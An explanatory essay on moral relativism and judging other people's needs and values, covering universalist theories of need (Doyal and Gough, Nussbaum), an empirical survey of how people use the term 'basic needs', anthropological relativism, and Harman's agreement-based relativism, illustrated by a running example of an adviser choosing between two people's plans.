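# Moral relativism, perspectivism and judging other people's needs and values

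## What it means to judge another person's needs and values

People differ in what they need, want and believe is right, and they judge one another on all three. Parents, doctors and officials often have to, because somebody must decide what to treat or pay for. Philosophers disagree about whose standards such judgments should use. Some appeal to a shared human nature, others to the customs of a group, to the kind of person in question, or to the individual's own wants and ideals. Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group or person. Chris Gowans finds early signs of this view in the Greek historian Herodotus and the sophist Protagoras (*Moral Relativism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004, revised June 2026).

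Suppose Lena has to advise Mara, who thrives on solitude and risk, and Tomas, who thrives on company and routine. She has a single budget to spend on them. It would pay for Mara to spend a winter alone in a mountain hut or for Tomas to spend a year in a shared house where dinner is always at seven, but not both.

Lena needs a standard before she can say whether a winter in the hut is good. She could use her own values, Mara's, their town's, or some measure that fits human beings in general. Suppose she judges Mara and Tomas each by what suits that person. The hut is then good for Mara and the house is good for Tomas, but Lena still can't decide which to spend the money on, because she doesn't know whether Mara would gain more from the hut than Tomas would from the house. Philosophers and economists call such a claim an interpersonal comparison, and some doubt that anyone can make one.

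Even with a way of comparing gains, Lena could have the facts wrong. Mara may say she loves being alone because she has never had good company. Or Lena, who likes company herself, may be unable to believe that anyone loves being alone. And if Lena does know that Tomas would be better off with less routine, she still has to ask whether she may do anything about it. John Stuart Mill, in *Individual Freedom*, an excerpt from *On Liberty* (1859), held that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling that person, though he thought it a good reason for arguing with them. So Lena has four questions, and answering one may not settle the others: by whose standard to judge, whether she can weigh one person's gain against the other's, whether she can know what each of them needs, and whether she may act on her view.

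### Needs, preferences, values and welfare

A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not the person wants it. Everyday talk is looser. Gillian Brock and David Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, give the example of Mary, who needs a hat. It makes sense to ask what for, and the answer might be that she burns in the sun. The philosopher David Wiggins calls this the instrumental sense of the word, in which the purpose could be almost anything, and separates it from a categorical sense in which avoiding harm is already part of the meaning. The difference matters because an arsonist needs a match, instrumentally speaking, and nobody has any reason to hand one over. A categorical need that is going unmet does seem to give other people a reason to help. (Which particular thing meets the need, the satisfier,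 can vary: water and weak tea will both do for thirst.)

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. People have preferences about things that will never affect them, such as who wins an election on another continent, so satisfying a person's preference does not always make that person better off.

A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or as a standard for judging conduct. To value something, a person must be at least somewhat motivated to act on it. Peter Railton (1986) observes in *Moral Realism* that nobody would believe a man who claimed to value honesty and never showed any inclination to act honestly. But a person can apply a standard without valuing it. Railton borrows David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it benefits him, and has him correctly admit that his attitude is unjust. The knave understands justice but doesn't care about it.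 Lena can likewise work out what Tomas's code requires of him without living by it herself.

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being*, uses the words "good for" to distinguish welfare from other kinds of value. A gift to a development charity may be morally good and good for the people it reaches, but that leaves open whether giving it was good for the giver.

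A man with a dangerous infection needs an antibiotic. His preference is not to take it, because the last course made him sick for a week. He also belongs to a congregation that leaves illness to prayer, and faithfulness to its teaching is one of his most important values. His welfare depends on how his life then goes, and reasonable people could disagree about what counts toward it. His recovered health certainly does, as does the nausea, and perhaps the shame of having given in. Somebody who says "he needs the medicine" is right, but hasn't established whether the man wants it, whether taking it would betray his values, or how his life as a whole would go.

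Railton has a milder case with the same structure. Lonnie, a traveller abroad, feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't feel it. Milk would make him worse, while clear fluids, which he finds distasteful, would make him better. Tad is in the same condition but happens to want clear fluids, so he drinks them and recovers while Lonnie stays listless. Both men need clear fluids, and this would be true even if Lonnie were convinced that he needed milk. Railton explains the different outcomes by how well each man's wants match his interests.

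Needs may not always come before desires. Brock and Miller report an example from James Griffin, in which a group of scholars must choose between an extension to their library and exercise equipment for their health. The equipment would meet something like a need, and the extension only an informed desire, but the scholars want the extension. Griffin finds it odd to suppose that anyone is obliged to give them the equipment instead. That seems right, but perhaps mainly because the scholars are only unfit. If the choice were between the extension and clean drinking water, fewer people would defer to their preference.

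### A good that varies with the person, a truth that varies with the judge

"Solitude is good for Mara and bad for Tomas" sounds like relativism. It isn't, and a good deal depends on seeing why.

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle illustrates the idea of a right amount with a trainer ordering food for athletes. If ten pounds is too much for someone and two pounds too little, the trainer does not automatically order six, because six would be too little for Milo, a champion wrestler, and too much for a beginner. The right ration is "not one, nor the same for all". But the truth of the trainer's judgment is not relative. Milo, the beginner and a stranger who has never wrestled all have the same reason to accept that six pounds is too little for Milo, and any of them who denied it would be wrong. Similarly, a size 38 shoe fits Mara and pinches Tomas, whatever size the shop assistant wears.

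A judgment that something is good for someone has to specify both the thing and the person. Solitude may be good for Mara but not for Tomas. The usual kind of relativism adds a third item, the standards of whoever is judging, so "solitude is good for Mara" can be true by one judge's standards and false by another's. The test for this kind of relativism is whether the truth of the judgment can change when the judge changes but Mara stays the same.

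Suppose Lena has a colleague from a community where living apart from one's family counts as a betrayal. They agree on every fact about Mara's temperament, including that the hut would do her good, but Lena thinks Mara does nothing wrong by going and the colleague thinks she does. Here the difference lies in the judges, and a relativist can hold that both are right, each by the standards of their own community. A moral objectivist, who holds that some moral judgments are true for everyone whatever standards they accept, would say that at least one of them is mistaken. The diet and shoe shop examples don't help to decide between the relativist and the objectivist.

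Both verdicts are true under what Gowans calls appraiser relativism, the more common kind, in which the relevant standards belong to the person judging. Under agent relativism, they belong to the person being judged, so every judge ought to reach the same verdict on Mara, the one her own code implies. In that respect, the verdict seems rather like a shoe size. But Milo needs his extra food whatever he or his city believes about food, whereas under agent relativism Mara's leaving is wrong only because of a code that she or her people accept.

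Whether the good depends on somebody's attitudes is a separate question from whether it is relative. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*, shows that something can be relative without depending on a mind, and vice versa. A man may be tall for a man and short for a professional basketball player, whatever anyone thinks. If "good" just meant "Caesar approves of it", goodness would depend entirely on Caesar's mind, but any two people who called the same thing good would still both be right or both be wrong. Lena can therefore believe that solitude is good for Mara *only because Mara likes it*, and also that anyone who denies it is good for Mara is mistaken.

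Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "good for", which has several uses that Fletcher (2012) separates in *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended*. "Solitude is good for Mara" can mean that solitude adds to her welfare. It can also mean only that Mara believes solitude is a good thing, or that she has reasons of her own to favour it, as a parent has reasons to favour a child's happiness even when it doesn't add to the parent's own welfare. Fritzson (2016), in *Good, Good For, and Good Relative To*, makes much the same distinction between what is good relative to a person, meaning good from that person's point of view, and what is good for the person. Fletcher adds that "It would be good for X to run the department" may mean only that the arrangement would be good overall, even if it makes X miserable. If Lena tells Mara that it would be good for her to take the hut,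 she could mean any of these things.

So differing needs alone don't establish moral relativism. Lena might think it right to send Mara into the mountains alone and wrong to send Tomas, and reach both verdicts from the single principle that she should do what makes each person's life go well. Gowans reports a similar argument about whole societies, that an apparent moral disagreement may come from people applying one shared value in different circumstances. In Railton's theory, the criteria of moral assessment are perfectly general, and it follows from their nature that "no one kind of life is likely to be appropriate for all individuals". According to Crisp, the most common view of welfare also applies a single account to everybody. A hedonist, for instance, thinks that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain for both Mara and Tomas, even though she gets her pleasure from the hut and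 he gets his from the house.

The analogy is limited because shoppers and shop assistants agree on what it means for a shoe to fit, while people disagree about what it means for a life to fit. Some think it means pleasure, others getting what one wants, and others having certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, whether or not one wants them. A relativist can accept everything said about Milo's dinner and still raise the same dispute about the standard of fit. The analogy shows that a good can vary from person to person while the truth about it stays the same, but not that there is such a truth about how to live.

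### Difference, truth and interference

The claims that people differ, that moral truth is relative, and that outsiders should not interfere tend to come up together, but each needs its own argument.

The claim that people differ is a factual one, but it can mean either that different things suit them or that they disagree about morality. Mara and Tomas could differ in everything that suits them and still agree completely about right and wrong. Gowans uses the term "descriptive moral relativism" for the stronger claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements matter much more than whatever they agree on. Anthropologists and psychologists can investigate this claim.

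Evidence that people disagree about morality cannot by itself establish that moral truth is relative. A relativist also has to claim that reasoning could not resolve the disagreements, and even then other conclusions are possible. A sceptic will conclude that nobody knows what is right, and others that moral judgments are not the sort of thing that can be true. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, J. David Velleman argues that relativists are nihilists if they only deny that there is a universal morality, and that they must also assert that there are local ones, with being wrong-for-a-people a real way of being wrong.

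Gowans reports that most philosophers think it is a mistake to derive the moral instruction "Do not interfere" from relativism. If the standards of Lena's community call for fetching loners back to the table, by those standards she ought to fetch Mara. Nor does the instruction follow from the fact that people need different things. *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, another chapter of Mill's *On Liberty*, uses a clothing analogy very close to Aristotle's diet example. Mill writes that a man can't get a coat or boots to fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that it is surely no easier to fit him with a life. Mill and Aristotle agree that people's needs differ, but Mill wants each person to choose for himself, while Aristotle has the trainer decide what Milo eats.

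### Four answers for Lena

The main positions give Lena different advice.

- A universalist about needs holds that some needs and goods are the same for all human beings, and would have Lena start from what anybody must have to avoid serious harm. She should make sure that Mara and Tomas both have those things before she pays for anything that suits only one of them.
- A moral relativist would have her ask what the standards of the relevant group allow and require, and judge the plans for the hut and the house by those. If Mara and Tomas belong to groups with different standards, she has no higher standard to appeal to.
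- A perspectivist, in the line of thought that philosophers associate with Friedrich Nietzsche, would have her treat a love of risk or of routine as the expression of a kind of person, with that kind's needs and drives. Her own valuing comes from such a standpoint too, and she should allow for this, though she can still compare one standpoint with another.
- A subjectivist about welfare would have her find out what Mara and Tomas each want and care about, because what is good for them depends on their own attitudes. Her own opinion of solitude has no authority over what is good for Mara.

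These views are partly compatible, in part because some of them address different questions. Moral relativism concerns right and wrong, while subjectivism about welfare concerns what is good for someone, and a person could accept either without the other. Lena might also apply a universal standard to food and shelter and let Mara and Tomas decide the rest. That division becomes difficult when Mara wants the hut with no radio and no way down before spring.

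## The case for needs and goods that all people share

A monk and a bond trader want very different lives, but untreated tuberculosis could kill either of them. Universalists about needs start from cases like this. They only have to show that some losses damage a human life whatever the person hoped to do with it, not that everyone wants the same things or would be happy living the same way. If they are right, Lena knows something about what Mara and Tomas need before asking them anything.

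### Whether every need hides an end

Universalism relies on Wiggins's categorical sense of "need", in which avoiding harm is already part of the meaning. The political philosopher Brian Barry denied that needs have this independent standing. Brock and Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, set out his 1965 argument that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y", and that only Y matters morally. Barry admitted that listeners can often guess Y, because it is obviously health or something close to it, but he still thought the need was derivative. On his view, a diabetic's need for insulin matters only because insulin keeps her alive.

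Wiggins answers that avoiding harm is not a further purpose that someone could replace with another. Pölzler (2021), in *Basic needs in normative contexts*, gives the example of a hunger striker, who has given up the goal of eating but still needs food.

Barry could reply that survival is still the end, even if the striker no longer shares it. That seems fair, but universalists can accept it. If every claim of need depends on an unstated end, and nobody can opt out of some of those ends, there are still needs that everybody has. Accepting it means, though, that universalists can't show that anyone owes people a thing just by calling it a need. They have to say what harm would follow without it, and why that harm is serious.

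On Wiggins's full definition, as Colton (2023) summarises it in *To Have a Need*, a person needs something if they have it in every realistic future in which they escape harm. "Realistic" excludes futures beyond the available money or technology and futures that depend on wrongdoing, so a person can need money for shoes even where shoes are easy to steal. Wiggins cares most about what he calls vital needs, where going without is bad for the person, nobody can do much to alter the need, and hardly anything else will do instead.

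Colton objects that people also need protection from harms that may never come. A driver needs a seatbelt even on a journey that would have ended safely without one. Similarly, Mara might go without a radio and still come down from the hut healthy in spring. Since that future is realistic, Wiggins's definition implies that she doesn't need one. Colton would ask whether the expected quality of her life depends on having the radio. This seems closer to what Lena means when she tells Mara to take it.

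### From any goal at all to health and autonomy

A definition of need doesn't settle which needs people have. The philosopher Len Doyal and the social policy scholar Ian Gough, in *A theory of human need* (1991), argued that everybody has two basic ones, physical health and autonomy. Gough, in *Lists and thresholds*, restates the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone grows up and acts within some form of social life, and has some idea of what is worth doing in it.
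2. Anything that disables a person from pursuing that idea, whatever it is, does them serious harm.
3. Nobody can pursue anything without a living, working body and the mental competence to deliberate and choose.
4. So everybody needs physical health and autonomy, including people whose goals have nothing in common.

The claim about bodies and minds comes from Kant and is hard to deny, since even a person who despises health must be well enough to act on that view. The argument depends more on the claim about harm. Doyal and Gough define serious harm as disablement, which they distinguish from unhappiness, so a grieving man may be unharmed in their sense and a cheerful one badly harmed. They defend this distinction with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, arguing that if needs were only preferences, nobody could find anything wrong with a society that keeps its members contented on drugs,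 sex and ignorance.

For Doyal and Gough, basic autonomy requires only that a person can form aims and make informed choices about how to pursue them. This depends on mental health, an understanding of one's culture, and some opportunities to act in it. They add "critical autonomy", the capacity to question the rules of one's culture and, in the extreme case, to leave for another, which also requires political freedom. Gough reports Des Gasper's objection that an argument about avoiding serious harm can't support this much, and admits that the objection has force. A villager who has never questioned her village's rules may still take a full part in its life, so the argument shows that she needs basic autonomy, but perhaps not critical autonomy.

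Even if everybody needs something, it doesn't follow that anybody else has to supply it. Doyal and Gough argue that a society which imposes duties on its members is inconsistent if it denies them what they need to carry out those duties. This argument works well for taxpayers and parents, but less well for infants, who have needs but no duties.

### One need, many satisfiers

People's lists of what they need vary widely. In Brock and Miller's example, members of a Bedouin tribe might name camels, swords and good copies of the Koran, while young New Yorkers might name internet access and reliable mass transit. A universalist replies that these are satisfiers, the particular things that meet needs everyone shares. Everybody needs protection from the hazards of their surroundings, for example, but an Inuit hunter and a farmer living among malarial mosquitoes should take different precautions.

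The reply leaves a gap between "everybody needs health" and anything that an official could act on. Doyal and Gough fill it with what they call universal satisfier characteristics, or intermediate needs. These are the properties through which things serve health or autonomy in any culture. Cuisines differ, but people get calories from all of them. Houses differ, but a house anywhere should keep out the weather. Doyal and Gough end up with eleven groups:

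- nutritious food and clean water
- protective housing
- a safe place to work
- safe physical surroundings
- safe birth control and childbearing
- appropriate health care
- stability and security in childhood
- close relationships with other people
- physical safety
- a secure livelihood
- appropriate education

The first six needs on the list mostly serve health, and the other five serve autonomy. To choose them, Doyal and Gough draw on the natural and social sciences and on the experience of the people concerned, and they expect the list to change as knowledge grows. They also try to answer the relativist in a difficult case, depression, which cultures explain in incompatible ways. According to Gough, sufferers across widely different cultures still share a core of disabling symptoms, including hopelessness, indecisiveness and lack of energy.

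A characteristic belongs on Doyal and Gough's list only if it contributes to everyone's health or autonomy. Sexual relationships don't qualify, because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. It is slightly doubtful whether close relationships qualify either. If Mara stays well through years of living alone, she seems to be a counterexample. Doyal and Gough could answer that she needed such relationships while she was growing up, or that very few adults stay well without them. Both answers are reasonable, but the second weakens the claim from everyone to nearly everyone.

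The distinction between needs and satisfiers can also hide differences in what people need, because any difference between two people becomes a difference in satisfiers if the need is described vaguely enough. In *Knowledge of Need*, McLeod (2011) allows for what he calls particular needs, which one person has and another lacks, such as the need for kidney dialysis. A universalist can redescribe dialysis as one person's satisfier for the universal need for health. That is true, but it doesn't help a patient with failing kidneys unless someone specifies dialysis. If solitude is the only thing that keeps Mara well, her need for it is about as firm as the patient's need for dialysis, even though Tomas has no use for solitude.

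### Questions that every society has to answer

In *Non-Relative Virtues*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1987) argues for a shared human good by starting from what she calls spheres of experience, areas of life in which more or less everyone has to make choices. Her examples, taken from Aristotle, include the fear of death, bodily appetites, the distribution of limited resources and the response to slights. She first defines a virtue as whatever it is to choose well in one of these spheres. Courage, for instance, is choosing well in the face of death and other serious dangers, and people can then argue about what that involves.

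She compares this with thunder. People named a noise in the clouds long before they knew what it was, and those who credited Zeus were wrong about the same noise that scientists later explained. Similarly, an ancient Greek who admired greatness of soul and a Christian who admires humility give rival answers to the question of how people should regard their own worth. No society can avoid that question, so different moral codes are at least about the same things.

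Nussbaum grants that a shared question may not have a single answer. Everybody hears thunder itself, whereas the fear of death is only the occasion for courage. She expects debate to eliminate the worst answers and perhaps leave a small number. She also grants that culture shapes the experiences. Drawing on Michel Foucault, she notes that the Greeks did not treat the gender of a sexual partner as especially important, so modern arguments about homosexuality don't simply continue theirs. But she thinks that bodies differ much less than ideas about bodies do, and that people who discuss hunger together find they are talking about the same problem.

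Nussbaum's argument from shared human features is most convincing for hunger and pain. Her list also includes humour, and it is hard to derive a standard for a good life from the fact that people everywhere make jokes. A relativist could also accept that all people share these features and still hold that each society's way of dealing with them is right by its own standards. To rule that out, Nussbaum has to show that some ways are better than others, and to show this she relies on examples such as slavery, which few readers will want to defend.

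Her later work proposes ten "central capabilities" that every government should secure for its citizens up to some threshold. Levine, in *introducing the Capabilities Approach*, lists them:

- a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional health
- practical reason, or planning one's own life
- affiliation with other people
- a relationship with other species
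- play
- some control over one's environment

A capability is something a person can do or be, whether or not she uses it. Gough, who thinks his own theory underplays this idea, points out that fasting is not the same as starving. For Nussbaum, it's enough that Mara could have company if she wanted it. The hut with no way down is a harder case, because in October Mara would be choosing to give up that option until spring.

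Nussbaum offers the list for political purposes, as something that people with different religions and philosophies could all accept, but Gough doubts that anyone has shown they would. She revised it after discussions in India and elsewhere, but he doesn't think this amounts to a systematic test against the values of the poor. He also finds it incredible that a relationship with animals and nature should rank with bodily integrity, and Nussbaum admits there is no consensus on that item. Amartya Sen, the economist who pioneered the capability approach, declines to fix a list because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, he thinks any list should stay open to revision. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum responds that capabilities can support a theory of justice only if somebody specifies which ones matter most. A provisional list might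 satisfy both of them, and she describes hers as open-ended.

Nussbaum began her work independently of Doyal and Gough, and Gough finds considerable overlap between their results. This is some evidence that they have found something real, though it would be stronger if they had come from less similar societies than Britain and the United States.

### Too thin or too local

In a review of Doyal and Gough's *A Theory of Human Need*, published under the same title, Soper (1993) describes a dilemma for anyone who lists the needs all people share. A more detailed list is more useful to a government, but its author is more likely to have mistaken local ideas of the good for human nature. Hardly any relativist would disagree with Aristotle that people need whatever is necessary for life and the good. But if Aristotle had been more specific, Soper suggests, he might have listed good meat, wine and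 leisure for male citizens, and something else for women and slaves. She still praises Doyal and Gough for facing the problem, and worries that relativism gives respectable cover to people who don't care about the deprivation of others.

In *Thinking about Human Need*, Doyal asks cultural pluralists to justify, in turn, their belief that pluralism is better than dictatorship. Presumably they believe this because people flourish under pluralism. But Doyal argues that without a universal account of what people need, "flourish" has no content and the defence of pluralism is circular. This is a good answer to pluralists who recommend pluralism to everybody, but it does not answer relativists who recommend nothing. It also does not resolve Soper's dilemma, because Doyal could be right that critics need a universal standard without having found the right one.

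The intermediate needs are a better answer, though they work better for some needs than for others. Nussbaum quotes a finding that there are no known ethnic differences in how human bodies metabolise nutrients, so a list can be quite exact about protein without being parochial. But two of Doyal and Gough's eleven items are "appropriate" health care and "appropriate" education, and whoever decides what is appropriate will probably apply local standards. A later article, *Basic human needs*, argues that needs described so abstractly can't guide concrete decisions, and that nobody can establish why they should come first. That seems too strong for thirst, since everybody knows what satisfies it and how urgent it is, but it's more plausible for education.

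### How much a universal need should count

Even if a need is universal, it may not deserve priority over what people want. In Griffin's example, scholars would rather have a library extension than the exercise equipment they are said to need. A utilitarian who counts welfare as the satisfaction of desires has no reason in principle to put a need ahead of a strong and well-informed desire.

One reply is that the scholars don't need the equipment. They may need exercise, but they could get it by walking to the library. The equipment isn't a vital need in Wiggins's sense, because it has many substitutes. Doyal and Gough's argument also seems to support the scholars. It holds that health matters because people can't pursue their goals without it, and these scholars are well enough to pursue theirs. It would be odd to refuse them their goal for the sake of their health.

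Doyal and Gough set a higher standard than the "well enough" this reply relies on. They want people to reach the best level of health and autonomy that any society has achieved, which in the late 1980s they judged to be Sweden's. For poorer countries, they proposed the records of Costa Rica and Sri Lanka as more realistic targets. By the Swedish standard, the scholars could well have an unmet need, but it's no longer clear why it should come before their library. When universalists set a higher standard, more needs count as unmet, and the case for putting each of them first gets weaker.

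Pölzler argues that if needs always came first, a state might have to spend millions on one patient's rare condition before it spent anything on an art museum. He therefore prefers to give needs extra weight while allowing other benefits to sometimes outweigh them.

Lena has the opposite problem. Mara and Tomas both have enough to eat, somewhere to live and the capacity to choose. If universalism sets only a low minimum standard, it gives her a reason to insist on the radio but not to prefer the hut to the house.

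Colton thinks that the ordinary notion of need is based on a fairly high standard, a life that is going well. People say that children need whatever will help them have good lives, and nobody says that a merely acceptable life is enough.

### What English speakers mean by "basic needs"

Pölzler, Tomabechi and Hannikainen (2023), in *Broad, subjective, relative*, tested how ordinary speakers use the term "basic needs". They ran three studies and registered their plans in advance. The studies covered thirteen features that philosophers have attributed to basic needs, including that going without them causes serious harm and that everyone has the same ones.

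In the first study, 149 people in the United States and Britain read about someone who lacked an unnamed thing, X, in circumstances where one of the features was missing. They rated whether the person could still have a basic need for X, on a scale from −3 (the feature is not required) to +3 (it is). Universality within a culture and universality across cultures scored about −1.4 and −1.5. Participants were divided over serious harm (−0.13) and slightly favoured requiring that a basic need help a person flourish (+0.31).

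These questions were rather abstract, so the second study, with 314 people, asked them to choose between pairs of plain statements. Some participants saw statements about what basic needs could or must be like:

| Statement about basic needs | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| People can be mistaken about their own | 90% |
| They must be more than something people just want | 81% |
| Meeting them must help people survive | 73% |
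| Meeting them must help people grow or live well | 54% |
| Going without must cause serious harm | 43% |
| They could not differ within a culture | 15% |
| They could not differ from one culture to the next | 12% |

Only 11 to 17 percent thought that basic needs must be independent of what the person or their culture believes about them. Answers about living well did not differ significantly from an even split.

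In the third study, 93 people explained basic needs in their own words. Of these, 67 (72 percent) mentioned survival, 31 (33 percent) mentioned flourishing, 7 mentioned avoiding harm, and none mentioned objectivity. Most of those who mentioned survival also mentioned something else.

Some of this rejection of universality may come from the wording, since "could not differ" is a very strong claim. When other participants in the second study chose between statements about what basic needs are actually like, 33 percent said that they do not differ between cultures, nearly three times as many as said that they could not. The other two thirds still disagreed. Pölzler and colleagues also considered whether people had confused needs with satisfiers. They asked participants in the first study what they had imagined in place of X, and most answered with things like food, water and shelter. This is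 some evidence against confusion, although a person who has "food" in mind may still be picturing rice in one country and bread in another. And somebody who says that needs differ may only mean that some people need dialysis, which any universalist would accept.

Participants also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Most thought that needs depend in some way on what people believe, but nearly all thought that people can be wrong about their needs. Pölzler and colleagues suggest that participants may have held both views in a qualified form, or may simply have been inconsistent. The participants were mostly young, averaging around 30, and all answered in English. The researchers warn against assuming that speakers of Indonesian or Japanese use their nearest equivalents of "need" in the same way.

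A survey like this can show what people mean by a word, but not what they need, because people can be wrong about their needs, as the participants themselves agree. McLeod gives the example of vitamin D. A person who doesn't get enough can develop rickets, and may need the vitamin without feeling the need or knowing about it. People would still need vitamin D even if everyone in the sample had denied that it was a basic need. To find out what people need, researchers have to look at what happens to those who go without, in more than one country.

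The findings matter to the many philosophers who prefer the word "needs" to more technical terms because everybody understands it and feels its force. They are free to define it more narrowly, but they can't then count on the public to understand it that way. If a minister promises to meet everybody's basic needs and means calories and shelter, many listeners will think she has promised them a chance to live well.

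## Moral relativism: right and wrong by the standards of a group

Even if everybody needs close relationships, groups differ on whether a grown daughter may leave home for the winter. A universalist can treat many such differences as different ways of meeting the same needs, while a moral relativist thinks that in some of these cases what is right differs from group to group.

Anthropology strongly influenced modern relativism. Franz Boas, who taught several leading American anthropologists of the early twentieth century, held that a scientist has to understand a society in its own terms. This is a rule about method, which an objectivist can also follow. Some of his students, including Ruth Benedict, drew a stronger conclusion. In a passage reproduced by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benedict wrote that the three societies she described were travelling "along different roads in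 pursuit of different ends", and that nobody could judge the ends of one by those of another.

While the United Nations was preparing a declaration of human rights, another of these students, Melville Herskovits, wrote a warning to the drafters. It appeared as the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). Herskovits argued that people develop their personalities only through their culture, so anyone who respects individuals must respect cultures too. He added that nobody had found a way to rank cultures, and that standards and values are relative to the culture they come from. He was writing against colonial rule, which its defenders had justified by calling other peoples backward.

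The point about ranking gives Herskovits little support, because if nobody can rank cultures, nobody can show that they all deserve respect either. He also wrote that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom", which implies that people whose society defines freedom as obedience are free only when they obey. He did allow that people with oppressive governments could appeal to deeper values in their own culture, but this helps them only if the culture has such values. The American Anthropological Association later changed its position. Its members voted for a declaration supporting human rights in 1999, and its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) calls such rights "inherent in human existence".

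Herskovits didn't explain what it means for a value to be relative to a culture, or which culture's standards apply when the judge and the person judged come from different cultures. Philosophers have since worked on both questions.

### One act, three codes

Lena sees nothing wrong with Mara going to the hut, but her colleague's community would call it a betrayal of the family. Suppose Mara's own people have a third code, which lets grown children live wherever they like as long as they come home if a parent falls ill. Mara plans to go without a radio and can't get down before spring, so by this code she shouldn't go.

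Appraiser relativism uses the judge's standards, so Lena is right to say "not wrong" and the colleague is right to say "wrong". Agent relativism uses the standards of the person judged, so both must apply the code of Mara's people. By that code, Lena is mistaken and the colleague is right for the wrong reason. The colleague would have to change her mind if Mara packed a radio and found a way down.

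The philosopher David Lyons thought appraiser relativism was more open to the charge of incoherence than agent relativism, because it seems to make the same act both wrong and not wrong. Agent relativism seems to avoid this problem by applying only one code to each act. But according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”*, Lyons pointed out that the problem returns if the agent belongs to two groups with conflicting norms.

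Relativists have two main ways of avoiding the contradiction, which differ over what a moral sentence means, such as the colleague's "It is wrong for Mara to go."

- On the first view, which philosophers usually attribute to Gilbert Harman and James Dreier, the speaker's context supplies part of the meaning, much as it does for "here" or "us". The sentence is true if and only if Mara's going violates the standards in force in the speaker's context. In Lena's mouth the same words would make a different claim.
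- On the second view, which philosophers usually attribute to John MacFarlane and Max Kölbel, the sentence makes the same claim whoever speaks it, and only its truth varies. In MacFarlane's version, the claim is true, as assessed by a given person, if and only if Mara's going violates the standards of that person.

| Whose standards fix the truth of the colleague's sentence | Colleague assesses it | Lena assesses it |
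|---|---|---|
| The speaker's | True | True |
| The assessor's | True | False |

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some writers call the first view contextualism and keep the word "relativism" for the second.

The first view avoids contradiction, but Lena then has to tell her colleague "What you said is true" and add that Mara does nothing wrong, which is an odd way to talk. On the second view she can say "That's false", so the two women do contradict each other. But neither has made a mistake by her own standards, which Kölbel calls faultless disagreement. Velleman thinks such disagreement is impossible. It is at least puzzling what either woman is trying to achieve by arguing if the other has missed nothing.

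The two views also differ over changes of mind. If the colleague moves to Lena's town and adopts its standards, on the first view what she said last year is still true, because she said it under her old standards. On the second view, she must now call it false. The second view seems closer to ordinary speech, since people who come to accept what they once condemned usually say they were wrong.

### Harman's agreements

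A theory of meaning shows how relativism could be coherent, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe it. The most influential argument for relativism comes from Harman's 1975 paper *Moral Relativism Defended* (available in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, 2015). He argues that morality arises when people reach a tacit agreement about how to treat one another, and that a large class of moral judgments makes sense only in relation to such an agreement.

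The class consists of what Harman calls inner judgments, such as "She ought to do it" and "It was wrong of him to do it". He analyses this "ought" as a relation between an agent *A*, a type of act *D*, some considerations *C*, and some motivating attitudes *M*. "*A* ought to do *D*" means roughly that, given *C* and *A*'s attitudes *M*, *D* is the course that the best reasons support. Speakers usually leave out *C* and *M* because they assume that they share *M* with the agent and their listeners. So the judgment implies that the agent has a reason to comply and that the speaker endorses that reason.

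One of Harman's examples is a contented employee of a murder business, brought up to respect the "family" and despise everyone else, who is assigned to kill a bank manager. An appeal to the manager's right to live would only make him laugh. Harman thinks it is a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill, because that would imply that he has a reason not to. People can still call him a criminal, hunt him down, and say that it is terrible that such killings happen. Harman also thinks "It was wrong of Hitler to do it" sounds too weak, because Hitler seems to have been beyond the reach of the relevant moral considerations. He argues that the size of the crime doesn't explain this, since the same words sound less odd about Stalin if one imagines that Stalin dreaded the killings and went ahead in anguish.

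Lyons had a simpler explanation for such cases. People may hold back from telling a hardened killer what he ought to do because it would be useless, or because they think it unfair to judge him by standards he doesn't share. Neither motive requires a relativist account of what "ought" means. This explains the examples well, but Harman doesn't rely only on them.

In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) gives a more general argument with two premises. The first is that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only through ignorance of the facts, poor reasoning or some mental defect. The second is that some people who are subject to moral demands reject, without any such failing, a demand that applies to others, and that no deeper demand they share explains the difference. It follows that people can be subject to different moral demands at the most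 basic level. To support the second premise, Harman cites the philosopher Richard Brandt's study of the Hopi, who did not seem to accept as strong a demand against making animals suffer as middle-class Americans did. Harman sees no sign that ignorance or confusion explained this.

The first premise is harder to accept than the second. It exempts the hired killer from the rule against killing because he sincerely doesn't care about it, and many philosophers would say that a moral demand can apply to someone who doesn't care about it. Harman replies that moral demands differ from legal ones. A law binds everyone in the territory whether or not they have any reason to obey it, but saying that someone *ought* to act means that they have a reason to. This is plausible for advice. If Lena tells Mara that she ought to stay with her family, Mara can fairly expect a reason that could move her. It's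 less plausible for prohibitions, which seem most needed for people who aren't moved by them.

Harman offers the hypothesis that the shared attitudes come from an agreement because it explains something otherwise puzzling. Most people treat the duty not to harm as stronger than the duty to help. They think that a doctor should help as many patients as possible, but may not cut up one patient to save five others with the organs. This would be strange if morality came from sympathy alone, but not if it came from bargaining between people of unequal power. Rich and poor would both gain from a rule against harming one another, but a strong rule of mutual aid would mostly burden the rich, so they would agree only to a weaker one.

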